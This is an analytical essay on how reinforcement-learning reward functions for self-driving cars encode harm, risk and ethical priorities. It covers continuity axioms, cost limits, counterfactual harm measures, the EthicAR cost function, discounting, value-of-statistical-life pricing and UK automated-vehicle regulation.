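Strict priority violates the axiom called continuity. Suppose you prefer *A* to *B* and *B* to *C*. Continuity requires that some gamble between the best and the worst be exactly as good as the one in the middle:

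$$pA+(1-p)C\sim B\qquad\text{for some } p \text{ between } 0 \text{ and } 1$$

Let *A* be arriving on time, *B* arriving late and *C* hitting a pedestrian. If avoiding collisions has strict priority, a gamble between *A* and *C* is worse than *B* whenever *C* has any chance of happening. If that chance is zero, the gamble is just *A*, which is better than *B*. Strict priority therefore violates continuity, which requires some probability of *C* at which the gamble and *B* are equally good.

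Cost limits violate continuity too, and they also violate independence, the axiom that mixing two options with the same third option leaves your preference between them unchanged. Bowling and colleagues show this with a small abstract example, and the parked van is another example. Suppose the limit is 0.05 collisions. Holding speed past the van carries a risk of 0.1, so braking is preferable. If a coin toss decides whether the car meets the van or takes an empty road, the risk of holding speed falls to 0.05. That is within the limit, and holding speed has the higher return, so it is now preferable even though nothing about the van has changed.

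It is open to dispute whether this counts against strict priority or against the axioms. Bowling and colleagues set out the axioms but don't try to show that every reasonable goal satisfies them. They mention a 1953 result by Melvin Hausner, who dropped the continuity axiom and obtained utilities with several dimensions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises another consequence, which is that a single reward can't represent incomparable goals. Two goals, perhaps justice and mercy, are incomparable if neither is better and they aren't equally good.

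In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) show that one reward function can put all policies in the same order as a rule that combines several rewards only if that rule is equivalent to a weighted sum. Limits on harm and strict rankings of the rewards both fail this condition, except in degenerate cases, such as a limit that every policy already meets.

This is consistent with the guarantee of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which concerns only the best policy. Skalse and Abate require the whole ordering of policies to be right because training seldom finds the best policy in a complex environment. Among the imperfect policies it does find, a weighted sum may give a higher score to one that causes slightly more harm but gets much more done.

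Engineers can still train for a strict ranking, but they need more than one reward. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents algorithms that take a list of reward functions and maximise the first, then the second among the policies that do best on the first, and so on. It also proves that the algorithms converge. Rosen and colleagues say the approach has had little uptake. One difficulty is that a neural network's estimates of harm almost never tie exactly, so a practical version has to treat small differences as ties. Within that tolerance, extra harm doesn't count against a policy, just as it doesn't below a limit on harm.

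*Reward is enough* (Silver et al., 2021) proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. It held that a single number can represent many kinds of goal, including weighted combinations of objectives. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew et al., 2022) argued in reply that a single number can't account for some aspects of intelligence, and that even where it does produce intelligent behaviour, it brings an unacceptable risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew et al., 2024) recommended separate rewards where values or stakeholders conflict.

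The two sides are partly arguing about different things. An agent could become highly capable by maximising one number even if no single number captures what its designers value. The theorems about weighted sums support Vamplew and colleagues on the question of values but have no bearing on the question of capability.

### Strict priority and risk

A single reward cannot express strict priority, but strict priority has a serious problem too. Almost every action carries some risk, so a car that ranks minimising expected collisions strictly above making progress will never leave its parking space if staying there is even slightly safer.

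The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised this problem for absolute moral prohibitions in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can prevent it only by shooting him. An absolutist holds that you must never intentionally kill an innocent person, however many lives it would save. But you aren't sure that the skier is innocent, because he may be trying to kill the ten.

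If any chance of innocence rules out shooting, the prohibition almost always applies, since we can rarely be certain that someone is guilty. So the absolutist might permit the shot if the chance that the skier is innocent is below some threshold, say 5 per cent.

Now suppose there are two skiers on two slopes, each threatening a different group of ten, and each with a 4 per cent chance of being innocent. Each shot is permissible on its own. But if the chances are independent, the probability of killing at least one innocent person by shooting both is

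$$1-0.96^2=0.0784$$

That is 7.84 per cent, which is over the threshold. The theory permits the first shot and permits the second, yet forbids doing both.

A cost limit on a driving agent has the same structure. A limit of 0.05 expected collisions per crossing lets the car take a 4 per cent risk at each of two crossings, but the same limit on the whole drive does not, because the two risks together exceed it. Engineers normally apply limits to whole episodes, which rules out taking both risks if the drive is one episode. But they also decide where an episode ends, and splitting the drive between the crossings would allow both risks again. It seems implausible that how engineers divide up the training data could determine whether endangering a pedestrian is morally permissible.

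Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty* (2008) that prohibitions protect individuals. Neither skier faces more than a 4 per cent chance of being wrongly killed, whatever happens to the other, so an absolutist has no reason to add the two risks. On this view, the threshold applies to each person, and shooting both skiers is permissible.

The reply removes the contradiction, but it leaves a problem that grows with the number of people exposed to risk. If a fleet of cars exposes each of a million people to an independent one-in-a-million risk of death, the probability that it kills at least one of them is about 63 per cent. A threshold on the risk to each person can permit this. Some people will think it should, since we already accept similar risks from ordinary traffic, but the prohibition on killing then no longer looks very absolute.

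Theorists often extend a moral principle to risky cases by multiplying the value at stake by its probability. In *Action, Deontology, and Risk* (2017), Sergio Tenenbaum rejects this assumption, which underlies the debate. He argues that uncertainty about the result changes which actions a person is choosing between. Taking a risk of killing is a different action from killing, and the rule against killing doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable. This is a good philosophical answer but less useful to an engineer, because someone still has to supply the rules for risky actions, and almost every action a driving agent takes is risky.

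In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010), Michael Huemer argues that theories with strict priorities are in danger of being irrelevant to actual decisions, making absurd demands, or permitting each of two acts while forbidding the pair. Among the training objectives, a strict ranking of expected harm is absurdly demanding, and a limit on each part of a drive permits each of two acts but forbids the pair. A weight avoids these problems, but only because it lets enough progress outweigh some risk to a person.

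### Recasting moral theories as rankings

A defender of rewards can respond that any moral theory needs only a ranking of outcomes. Some philosophers argue that one can "consequentialise" any plausible moral theory by ranking outcomes so that the theory's right acts are always those with the best outcome. James Dreier made the case in *Structures of Normative Theories* (1993), and Douglas Portmore developed it in *Consequentializing Moral Theories* (2007).

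The method counts an act as part of its outcome. On some moral theories, you may not kill one person even to stop two other people from each committing a murder. Ranking outcomes by the number of killings would favour killing the one person, which these theories forbid. But we can rank outcomes relative to the person acting, so that your ranking places an outcome in which you kill below one in which two others do. The best outcome available to you is then the one in which you refrain.

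A reward function can easily treat harm the agent causes differently from harm in general. A designer can subtract points only for collisions that the agent itself causes, and MoralityGym includes norms against the agent's causing harm alongside norms against harm in general. But such a ranking may reveal little about the ethical reasons behind it. A designer could turn any theory with one right action in each state into a reward function by giving +1 for that action and −1 for every other. The designer would need to know the right action in every state beforehand, though, and the reward function would not include the theory's reasons. Portmore's equivalence concerns which acts are right, and two theories can agree on that while disagreeing about why.

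Campbell Brown argues in *Consequentialize This* (2011) that consequentialism can't reproduce the verdicts of every moral theory. Brown takes consequentialism to involve three conditions: it gives everybody the same ranking, it never leaves a person with only wrong options, and, roughly, its verdicts about different choices fit together in one ranking. Each condition rules out some moral theories.

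Dreier and Portmore can give up the first condition, since their rankings are relative to the person acting. But this doesn't help with moral dilemmas, in which every option is wrong, because if the right option is the best available and there are finitely many options, at least one is always right. Rosen and colleagues acknowledge that their morality chains have a similar limitation, since a strict order can't represent tragic conflicts between norms of equal force. The extended version of *MoralityGym* lists suitable chains for dozens of famous dilemmas, but its entry for *Sophie's Choice*, in which a mother must decide which of her children will die, is "No morally acceptable choice".

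This can make a practical difference even when the agent takes the least bad option, because the losing consideration can still matter afterwards. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that somebody who misses dinner to save a drowning child did the right thing and may still owe their friend an apology. A weighted sum of rewards doesn't represent that obligation, because once the rescue has the higher total, the broken promise has no further effect on what the agent should do.

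## What a harm term counts as harm

Weights, rankings and limits all apply to some measure of harm, which so far has been the number of collisions. But a collision penalty does not distinguish between contact, injury, harm and wrong. Contact is one body touching another, and injury is damage to a person's body. Harm, on the most widely accepted definition, means being worse off than one would otherwise have been. A wrong is treatment that gives somebody a legitimate complaint.

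A plain collision penalty subtracts the same number of points for hitting a van's bumper as for hitting a child. A car that rolls into the bumper at walking pace makes contact but injures nobody. If a child runs out from behind a van, too close for any driver to stop, a slow and careful car may harm the child without wronging anyone. A car can also injure its passenger without harming her overall, if it brakes so hard that the seat belt bruises her but avoids a crash that would have killed her.

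### From contact to injury

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, cite a dozen driving papers with a flat penalty of this kind. They object that a minor bump at low speed then costs as much as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Some designers subtract more for a pedestrian than for a vehicle. Others use the damage from the crash, which a simulator can supply but which is extremely hard to calculate on a real road. Another option uses the car's own speed *v* at impact, with a constant *x* that the designer picks:

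$$r=-x\,(v^2+0.5)$$

If the car's speed is measured in metres per second, the penalty for a crash at 10 is 67 times the penalty for a crash at 1. But if the car is standing at a red light when a motorcyclist rides into it at 20 metres per second, the penalty is 0.5*x*, the smallest possible, even though the motorcyclist may die. The penalty is therefore a poor measure of the injury, though it might be a fair measure of the car's part in the crash.

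EthicAR's cost function comes closer to measuring injury. Li and Okhrin took its severity formula from Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, who had written it for a conventional planner that scores possible paths while the car drives. The formula begins with the effective collision speed, which is roughly how much the crash changes a road user's velocity. For road user A in a collision with B, it is

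$$\Delta v_A=v_{\text{rel}}\,\frac{m_B}{m_A+m_B},\qquad v_{\text{rel}}^2=v_A^2-2v_Av_B\cos\alpha+v_B^2$$

Here *m* is mass, *v* is speed, α is the angle between the two directions of travel, and *v*_rel is the speed at which the two approach each other. The fraction assigns the larger share of *v*_rel to the lighter one. Suppose a 1,600 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a stationary 80 kg pedestrian. The pedestrian's effective collision speed is 10 × 1600/1680, or about 9.5 metres per second. The car's is 10 × 80/1680, or about 0.5 metres per second.

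A logistic function, which rises in an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, converts this speed into harm:

$$H=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,c_0-c_1\Delta v-c_{\text{area}}}}$$

Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the curve to American crash records, so *H* estimates the probability of an injury that doctors would rate as serious or worse. Li and Okhrin set *c*₀ to 4.457 and *c*₁ to 0.177. The term *c*_area adjusts for a hit to the side or rear. Without that adjustment, *H* is about 0.059 for the pedestrian and 0.012 for the people in the car. If the car travels at 20 metres per second, *H* for the pedestrian rises to 0.25.

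At an effective collision speed of zero, *H* is still 0.011, so the formula gives even the gentlest touch about a 1 per cent chance of serious injury. More importantly, the formula may not distinguish people inside vehicles from people outside them. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted separate curves for the two groups, but Li and Okhrin list only one set of coefficients. If that set applies to everybody, the formula gives a pedestrian and a belted driver the same chance of serious injury for the same change in velocity.

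Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately exclude damage to property, age, gender and quality of life from the formula. They also decline to say whether death is worse than a life-long disabling injury. *H* therefore gives the same value to a crash that would certainly kill somebody and one that would certainly cause a serious injury they survive. For the purposes of training, this treats the two crashes as equally harmful, though one can defend the decision not to rank them as modesty about a hard question.

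### Sharing out the risk

The risk to each road user is the probability of a collision multiplied by *H*, and EthicAR uses the highest value along the planned path. The cost function then has to turn several people's risks into one number. It does this with three principles, which Li and Okhrin weight equally:

$$J=\omega\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i+\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}|R_i-R_j|+\bigl(\max_i H_i\bigr)^{\gamma}\right)$$

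The first term is the average risk *R* over all *n* road users. The second is the average difference in risk between any two road users, so it is zero when everybody bears the same risk. The third is the worst injury that anyone could suffer, whatever its probability.

These principles can favour different manoeuvres. Suppose one manoeuvre gives two cyclists risks of 0.10 and 0, and another gives each of them 0.06. The first has the lower average risk, but the second distributes risk more equally. The table adds a third manoeuvre that is worse for both cyclists than the first.

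| Risks to the two cyclists | Average | Difference | Sum of the two terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 and 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 0.06 and 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 0.14 and 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.14 |

Many people would prefer the second manoeuvre to the first because it spares one cyclist from bearing all the danger. But if the worst possible injury is the same throughout, the cost function also ranks the third manoeuvre above the first, even though the third puts both cyclists at greater risk. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is a standard objection to valuing equality for its own sake. Halving the weight on equality would prevent this for any number of road users, because raising anyone's risk would then never lower the total of these two terms.

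The worst-case term has a different weakness because it ignores probability. It is larger for a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a pedestrian at 20 metres per second than for an even chance of hitting one at 10, since *H* is 0.25 at the higher speed and 0.059 at the lower. Geisslinger and colleagues, who trace the principle to John Rawls's theory of justice, include the exponent γ to discount the term. Because *H* is below 1, an exponent above 1 makes the term smaller, but it doesn't change which of two cases scores worse.

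Their planner has another principle that EthicAR leaves out. It gives less weight, though never zero, to the risk to road users who are responsible for the danger, such as a pedestrian who runs in front of the car knowing that it will stop. Drivers of motor vehicles always bear a little responsibility because of their vehicles' mass. Only this part of the formula depends on who is at fault, and it is the hardest part to apply. As Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge, a careless pedestrian differs from one who is running for their life, and a car can't easily distinguish the two.

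### Worse off than what?

An estimate of injury covers only what is likely to happen, but judging whether somebody is harmed also requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. On the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms a person if they would have been better off, on balance, without it. If a car brakes and bruises a passenger who would otherwise have died, the braking benefits her on this account.

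Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Both have a death rate of 20 per cent, so an objective that counts deaths can't distinguish them. A counterfactual measure of harm can, because treatment 1 kills nobody, whereas half of the patients killed by treatment 2, or 10 per cent of all patients, would have recovered without it.

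To measure this, Richens and colleagues compare the action with a default action. If *U* is how well things turned out for the person and *U*\* is how well they would have turned out under the default, the harm is

$$h=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(0,\;U^{*}-U)\bigr]$$

The expectation averages over what might have happened under the default, given what did happen. Because of the maximum with zero, cases in which the person gained don't cancel those in which they lost. A designer can subtract λ*h* from the objective, where λ sets how much worse it is to cause a loss than to miss an equal gain.

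The plain account has well-known problem cases. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian whom a lorry would otherwise have hit a second later, with the same result. The pedestrian is no worse off than without the car, so the account implies that the car did no harm. Or suppose a robotaxi passes a stranger walking home in the rain. The stranger would have been better off with a lift, so the account implies that the robotaxi harmed them by driving on. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, quote the philosopher Ben Bradley, who concluded from such cases that harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble" and that we should replace it with better-behaved notions.

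Richens and colleagues handle the stranger by treating driving on as the default, and the lorry by measuring only the car's direct effect, holding fixed that the lorry hit nobody. But measuring only the direct effect doesn't suit every case. In one of their examples, a thief takes one dollar from Bob, which stops another thief from taking two. In another, Alice shoots Bob dead to spare him death by torture. The two examples have the same causal structure, but intuitively the thief harmed Bob and Alice didn't, so Richens and colleagues count only the direct effect in the first and the total effect in the second. They regard these as two kinds of harm and leave it to the user to say which is relevant. That seems right to me, but it means a designer can't use the formula to decide which kind to penalise.

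### When conditions change

Richens and colleagues also prove that objectives without such comparisons can lead to harmful choices when conditions change. They call an objective factual if it is the expected value of some function *J*(*a*, *x*, *y*) of the action, context and outcome. Ordinary rewards are factual in this sense.

The theorem concerns an agent that takes a single action in a context it cannot affect, with no hidden factor that influences both action and outcome. It assumes that, for any context *x*, the person's utility is "outcome dependent" for the default action and two others. This means that for any two of these three actions, *a*ᵢ and *a*ⱼ, the best result of one is better than the worst result of the other:

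$$\max_y U(a_i,x,y)>\min_y U(a_j,x,y)$$

Under these assumptions, for every factual objective, some change in how outcomes depend on actions and context makes it "strictly harmful", even if the agent is then retrained on the same objective. An objective is strictly harmful if at least one of its best policies sometimes takes an action when an alternative had less expected harm and no less expected utility. If the objective is the person's own utility, the result holds with only the default and one other action. The objective that subtracts λ*h* is never strictly harmful for any λ above zero.

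One of their examples concerns the dose of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. In their model, results vary more at higher doses, so an objective that penalises variability favours lower, less harmful doses. If conditions change so that results vary most among untreated patients, the same objective selects a dose that is less effective and more harmful than the one with the greatest expected benefit.

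A driving agent easily meets the condition on utility, since braking that ends well is better than swerving that ends badly, and swerving that ends well is better than braking that ends badly. But the theorem establishes only that a damaging change exists, and that change may never occur on a real road. When the objective is the person's own expected utility, the harmful action can only tie with a less harmful one, because the agent would have chosen the less harmful action if its expected utility were higher. Harm here always means harm relative to the chosen default.

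The theorem still gives good reason to doubt that designers can build harm avoidance into ordinary rewards once and for all. In a simulator, though not in a hospital, they could instead rerun the scene with the default action and penalise the difference in outcome. The reward would then also depend on what would have happened.

### A rival definition

Beckers and colleagues compare a person's situation with a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. On their definition, an action harms someone if it leaves them below that level and if choosing it over some alternative caused this outcome instead of a better one. The harm is strict if, in addition, the alternative would not have left them worse off than the action did.

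In their example, a self-driving car finds a stationary vehicle ahead on a motorway. The car will hit the vehicle in eight seconds, and Bob, the car's driver, may need ten to take over. The car steers into the safety fence and injures him. Hitting the vehicle would have injured him more severely, but Bob says that if the car had alerted him, he would have steered round it.

Let Bob's wellbeing be 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 after hitting the fence and 0 after hitting the vehicle, with a default of 1. Beckers and colleagues' test for causation allows other facts to be held fixed as they actually were. If we hold fixed that the car never hit the vehicle, Bob would have been unhurt without the fence, so the car harmed him. If the car's only alternative was to do nothing, the harm wasn't strict, because he would have ended up at 0. If it could have alerted him, and he is right about his driving, the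 harm was strict. Bob and the manufacturer therefore disagree about which options to count, and the definition doesn't settle that.

Each group offers a counterexample to the other's account. Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug to which the patient has a rare and terrible reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the prescription causes no harm by Richens and colleagues' measure. Richens and colleagues reply that someone asking whether the drug was harmful would naturally take no treatment as the default.

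Richens and colleagues in turn imagine a drowning soldier whose officer decides not to attempt a rescue. One enemy sniper would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried, and a second shoots him because the officer doesn't. The soldier would have died either way. But a rescue would have saved him if we hold fixed that the first sniper didn't fire, so the rival definition implies that the officer harmed him.

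Both definitions need a default, and choosing one takes moral judgement. Beckers and colleagues point out that a customer who leaves no tip plausibly harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. Whether a car harms a cyclist by making them slow down depends on whether the cyclist was entitled to keep going. Engineers can't derive that entitlement from crash records, so someone has to decide it, as they do the size of the penalty.

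### Wrongs without injury

Suppose a car intimidates a cyclist into pulling over by following a metre behind, without touching them. A broad account of harm can include the cyclist's fear and lost time, but a measure of physical injury can include only the chance of a crash.

EthicAR's collision estimate first checks whether the outlines of the car and the cyclist would overlap if both kept to their expected paths. If they wouldn't, the estimated probability of collision is zero. A pass that leaves the cyclist ten centimetres of room therefore counts as no risk, though any cyclist would have reason to object to it.

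Deception can be wrong even when it leaves nobody worse off. A car might edge forward at a junction, as if about to pull out, so that an approaching driver slows down and leaves a gap. If that driver would have reached the next red light at the same time anyway, they lose nothing, but the bluff still manipulates them. A car that drives down an empty closed lane to pass a queue also injures nobody and may delay nobody by more than a second, but it takes an advantage that everyone else in the queue has given up.

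A rule breach can be serious without causing a crash. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways in an order effective 11 November 2026. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, another appeared to try to get round a traffic break, in which highway patrol officers hold vehicles back. Waymo said that no collisions or injuries resulted, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

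The department cited the danger of repeated entries into zones where construction workers were present. Similar incidents on 18 May had already led to restrictions. A flat collision penalty would have subtracted nothing for any of these incidents. A penalty based on the probability of injury might have subtracted something, if the system had predicted where the workers would be. Neither penalty would have counted the breach itself, which would still have been a breach if the zone had been empty.

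We cannot infer anything about Waymo's training objective from these events, because a car may enter a closure when its software fails to recognise the cones, whatever its designers rewarded or penalised.

### What the harm term leaves out

If a reward function has no term for deception, a drive in which the car bluffs receives the same return as an otherwise identical drive in which it doesn't. If the bluff saves a tenth of a second, the drive with the bluff receives a higher return. This is true even if the designers hate deception. Such omissions are common. Abouelazm and colleagues list nine papers whose reward functions leave out passenger comfort, and say that this makes the learned driving worse.

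A designer can reply that a penalty may also reduce harms it doesn't name. A policy that keeps well away from cyclists to avoid hitting them will also avoid frightening them. There is some evidence for this. In one of Li and Okhrin's simulated scenes, EthicAR stayed behind a cyclist on a narrow road, while an agent without the ethical cost overtook and left an uncomfortably small gap. The "selfish" version, trained to count only the risk to its own vehicle, also put other people at less risk than the agent without the ethical cost did.

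A selfish cost works as a proxy for harm to others only when harm to the car and harm to others rise and fall together. Two cars of equal mass have the same effective collision speed, so a car that protects itself also protects the other. But in the collision at 10 metres per second, *H* was 0.059 for the pedestrian and only 0.012 for the car, of which 0.011 was the amount the formula assigns to any contact. A selfish cost is therefore a much weaker proxy for the safety of pedestrians, who need protection most.

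A collision penalty can encourage deception. A bluff that makes another driver stop may lower the chance of a crash at the junction. If it does, a larger penalty for crashing makes the bluff more attractive.

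## How designers' value choices enter the reward

Someone has to decide that the penalty is 15 points for hitting a cyclist and zero for bluffing another driver. Parts of the training set-up that seem purely technical also affect how much risk the trained car imposes, and on whom.

### Where designers choose

Designers have to choose which events affect the reward. Knox and colleagues list eight things that matter in driving: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on the world outside the car. EthicAR's reward function covers progress, collisions and comfort but has no term for red lights. If the car runs a red light without endangering anybody, it loses no reward and arrives sooner.

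The weights in a reward function can imply priorities that its designers probably didn't hold. Dosovitskiy and colleagues, who released the driving simulator CARLA in 2017, trained an agent that gained 1 point for each metre of progress. As Knox and colleagues report the formula, the agent lost 0.00002 points for the worst possible collision damage and 2 points, or 100,000 times as much, for moving the whole car onto the pavement. A collision also ended the episode, so the agent still had a reason to avoid one, but it is hard to believe that anyone thought driving onto the pavement was that much worse than a serious crash.

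The rules for ending an episode can also determine how heavily a crash counts. *Learning hierarchical behavior and motion planning for autonomous driving* (2020), from the same audit, deducts 50 points if the car crashes or runs out of time. The time limit is the time the route would take at 10 km/h, so a car that has not finished a one-kilometre route after six minutes loses as much as one that has hit somebody.

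Discounting makes later harm count for less. CIRL, the system that subtracted 100 points for hitting a pedestrian, used a discount factor of 0.9 and steps of a tenth of a second. A collision five seconds ahead is 50 steps away, so its penalty counts for 100 × 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a point. Driving 1 km/h faster for a single step earns twice that. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same penalty would count for about 60 points, and in LeTS-Drive, which doesn't discount, it would count in full. Engineers usually discount because it helps the algorithm learn. Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* that researchers may adjust how far ahead an agent plans until it does what they want, but on a real road this also determines which burdens fall on other people.

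When there is a separate harm term, designers choose whose risk it includes. Under a cost limit of 0.6, the version of EthicAR that counts everybody's risk imposed an average risk of 0.071 on others in the tests, compared with 0.099 for the selfish version. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the two costs are different sums and the same limit may be easier to meet for one than for the other. Li and Okhrin also chose to treat all road users equally, but they mention that a designer could give extra weight to pedestrians and cyclists.

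The risk limit matters about as much. When Li and Okhrin relaxed it from 0.6 to 1, the ethical version's risk to others rose from 0.071 to 0.099, the same as the selfish version's under the stricter limit. They tested several limits to see how the agent responded, so anyone putting the car on a road would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

When designers choose training scenarios, they also choose how often the agent practises dangerous ones. Li and Okhrin used 1,300 scenes from six American cities, and in most steps the ethical cost was close to zero. They therefore made the algorithm replay more often the experiences from which it had most to learn, including rare, dangerous moments. An agent trained without this change, but with the same reward function, ethical cost and limit of 0.6, imposed more than twice as much risk on others (0.165 instead of 0.071).

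Finally, designers choose what the agent can observe. EthicAR's policy receives the positions and speeds of up to eight nearby vehicles and up to four pedestrians or cyclists. If six people are waiting at a crossing, it has no information about two of them. It also can't tell a child from an adult, so no penalty could teach it to take more care around children, except through differences in how they move. Lambert and colleagues give the more extreme example of a car whose sensors cover only the road surface, which leaves pedestrians responsible for keeping out of its way.

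### Judgements about injury or aids to learning?

It seems to follow that reward designers make value choices whether or not they think of them that way:

1. The weights in a reward function fix how much injury counts against other goods.
2. Fixing how much injury counts against other goods is a value choice.
3. So designers who set the weights have made a value choice.

The first premise follows from arithmetic, at least when the harm term represents injury. The second is less certain than it looks because of how designers choose the numbers. Eight of the teams whose work Knox and colleagues audited described their process, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained an agent, watched it drive, and changed the weights or the terms until they were satisfied with its driving.

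A designer might start with a collision penalty of 100 points, find that the car never moves, and cut the penalty to 10, after which it drives. She chose the new number because it works with her algorithm, and she still thinks injuries are as bad as she did before.

Whether she has made a value choice depends on what "value choice" means. If it means a decision that affects how much the car will risk other people's safety, she has made one, whatever she was thinking about. She is also responsible for it, just as a builder who picks a beam because it was in stock is responsible for how much weight the floor will bear. But if it means a judgement about how much injury matters, the second premise is false, and her penalty of 10 points isn't evidence of what she values.

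We therefore have to distinguish the values a designer intends from the values the numbers imply. The numbers in most of the audited reward functions implied that a guaranteed crash was better than staying parked, but probably nobody on those teams would have endorsed that ranking. On the designer reading, "encodes ethical priorities" is a claim about intended values, so the code alone can't establish it.

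A penalty for harm may reflect the designer's judgement about injury, or it may be set low only so that an unskilled agent keeps practising. One way to tell which is to ask whether the designer would change the weight if the learning algorithm improved. A penalty kept low for practice should rise as the agent improves, while one based on a judgement about injury should stay the same. Similarly, Knox and colleagues accept setting weights by trial and error when the reward openly serves as guidance, or when watching the agent changes the designer's view of what good driving is. Otherwise, they warn, the weights may suit only the algorithm and the situations the designer happened to test. They also suspect that designers usually train the final agent for longer than the trial ones, which would mean that designers choose the weights by watching less experienced agents.

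Tuning still involves a value judgement, because the designer has to decide when to stop. She stops when the car drives acceptably, which means deciding how many near misses and how much dawdling to tolerate. The philosopher Richard Rudner gave the general argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We rightly demand more certainty that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

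The designer's hypothesis is that her car is safe enough. Suppose it completes 75 test scenes, the number Li and Okhrin used, without a collision. A car that crashes in almost 4 per cent of such scenes would also complete all 75 without a collision one time in twenty. This evidence may be enough for a research demonstration, but it is nowhere near enough for everyday use, such as driving children to school.

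Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and leave the decision to others. A designer could likewise report an estimated collision rate and let her employer or a regulator decide. But someone must still decide whether to put the car on the road, and that person then makes the value judgement. Rudner's argument therefore applies well to the decision to accept a policy, but it doesn't show that any particular weight in the reward function expresses a judgement about injury.

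### Putting a price on risk

Knox and colleagues suggest measuring every effect of a drive in money, so that designers wouldn't have to invent weights to combine them. Some effects are hard to convert. Breaking traffic laws, for example, can lead to fines, lost time and even prison, and there is no obvious way to add these up. But governments already publish a monetary value for deaths, which designers could use.

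The value of a statistical life measures what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying. If each of a million people would pay $14.20 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), updated in March 2026, gives $14.2 million as the current American figure for analyses with a base year of 2025. The method comes from the department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013), which set the value at $9.1 million for 2012. The increase since then reflects higher prices and incomes.

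At the crossing, such a price would make the car far more careful. Suppose a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, so that a second's delay costs about half a cent. The car would then brake whenever the chance of killing somebody was above about one in 2.6 billion. If one collision in ten is fatal, the threshold for a collision is about one in 260 million, and counting injuries would lower it further. With its 50-point penalty, the car braked only when the chance of a collision was above one in 54. If the one point it loses by braking is worth the same as a second's delay, the penalty for hitting a pedestrian is equivalent to about 28 cents.

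Many people object to any such price, though any designer who picks a finite penalty has also set one, probably without knowing what it is. Kant held that what has a price can be replaced by something equivalent, whereas a person has dignity and no equivalent. The usual reply is that the figure prices small changes in risk, not people, which is why nobody would agree to die for $14.2 million. This is a good reply for ordinary driving, where the risks are small, but it doesn't help when somebody is nearly certain to die, because we can't infer much about how to treat a large risk from what people will pay to avoid a tiny one.

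Another objection is that rich people can pay more for safety than poor people. Using a single national figure avoids valuing rich pedestrians above poor ones in the same city. But the figure rises with incomes, so the same method would give a car a smaller penalty for killing somebody in a poorer country.

The hardest objection to answer is about consent. People who accept a slightly riskier job for higher pay take that risk for their own benefit, while a pedestrian bears the risk of somebody else's faster trip. Most of us are sometimes pedestrians and sometimes passengers, and might agree on one rate for both, but a child who walks to school and never rides in a robotaxi gains little from that agreement. This is a reason to use the published value as a minimum, which would still be useful because many published penalties seem to be far below it.

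### What the law and ethics guidance require

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must publish principles for deciding which self-driving vehicles may use the roads. The principles must aim to make those vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make the roads safer than they would otherwise be. "Careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for human driving, according to the UK Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. The department published ten draft principles on 17 June 2026 in *Automated vehicles* (2026). The consultation ran until 9 September, and the final version is due before Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026).

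The standard is higher than average human driving, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. Some respondents to an earlier consultation still thought it too low for machines. The department decided against a numerical target, such as a percentage reduction in collisions, because early fleets will be too small to give statistically significant results, a fair benchmark is hard to choose, and collision figures are available only after the decision to authorise a vehicle. The principles describe behaviour instead, so a designer can't use them to calculate a penalty.

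They do bear on several of the other choices, though. They would require vehicles to obey traffic laws and temporary restrictions, including roadworks, which affects the events a reward function should cover. Vehicles should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group and be considerate around those most at risk, which affects whose risk a harm term should include. Any comparison with human drivers should use data representative of unimpaired British drivers, so results from American streets may not be enough.

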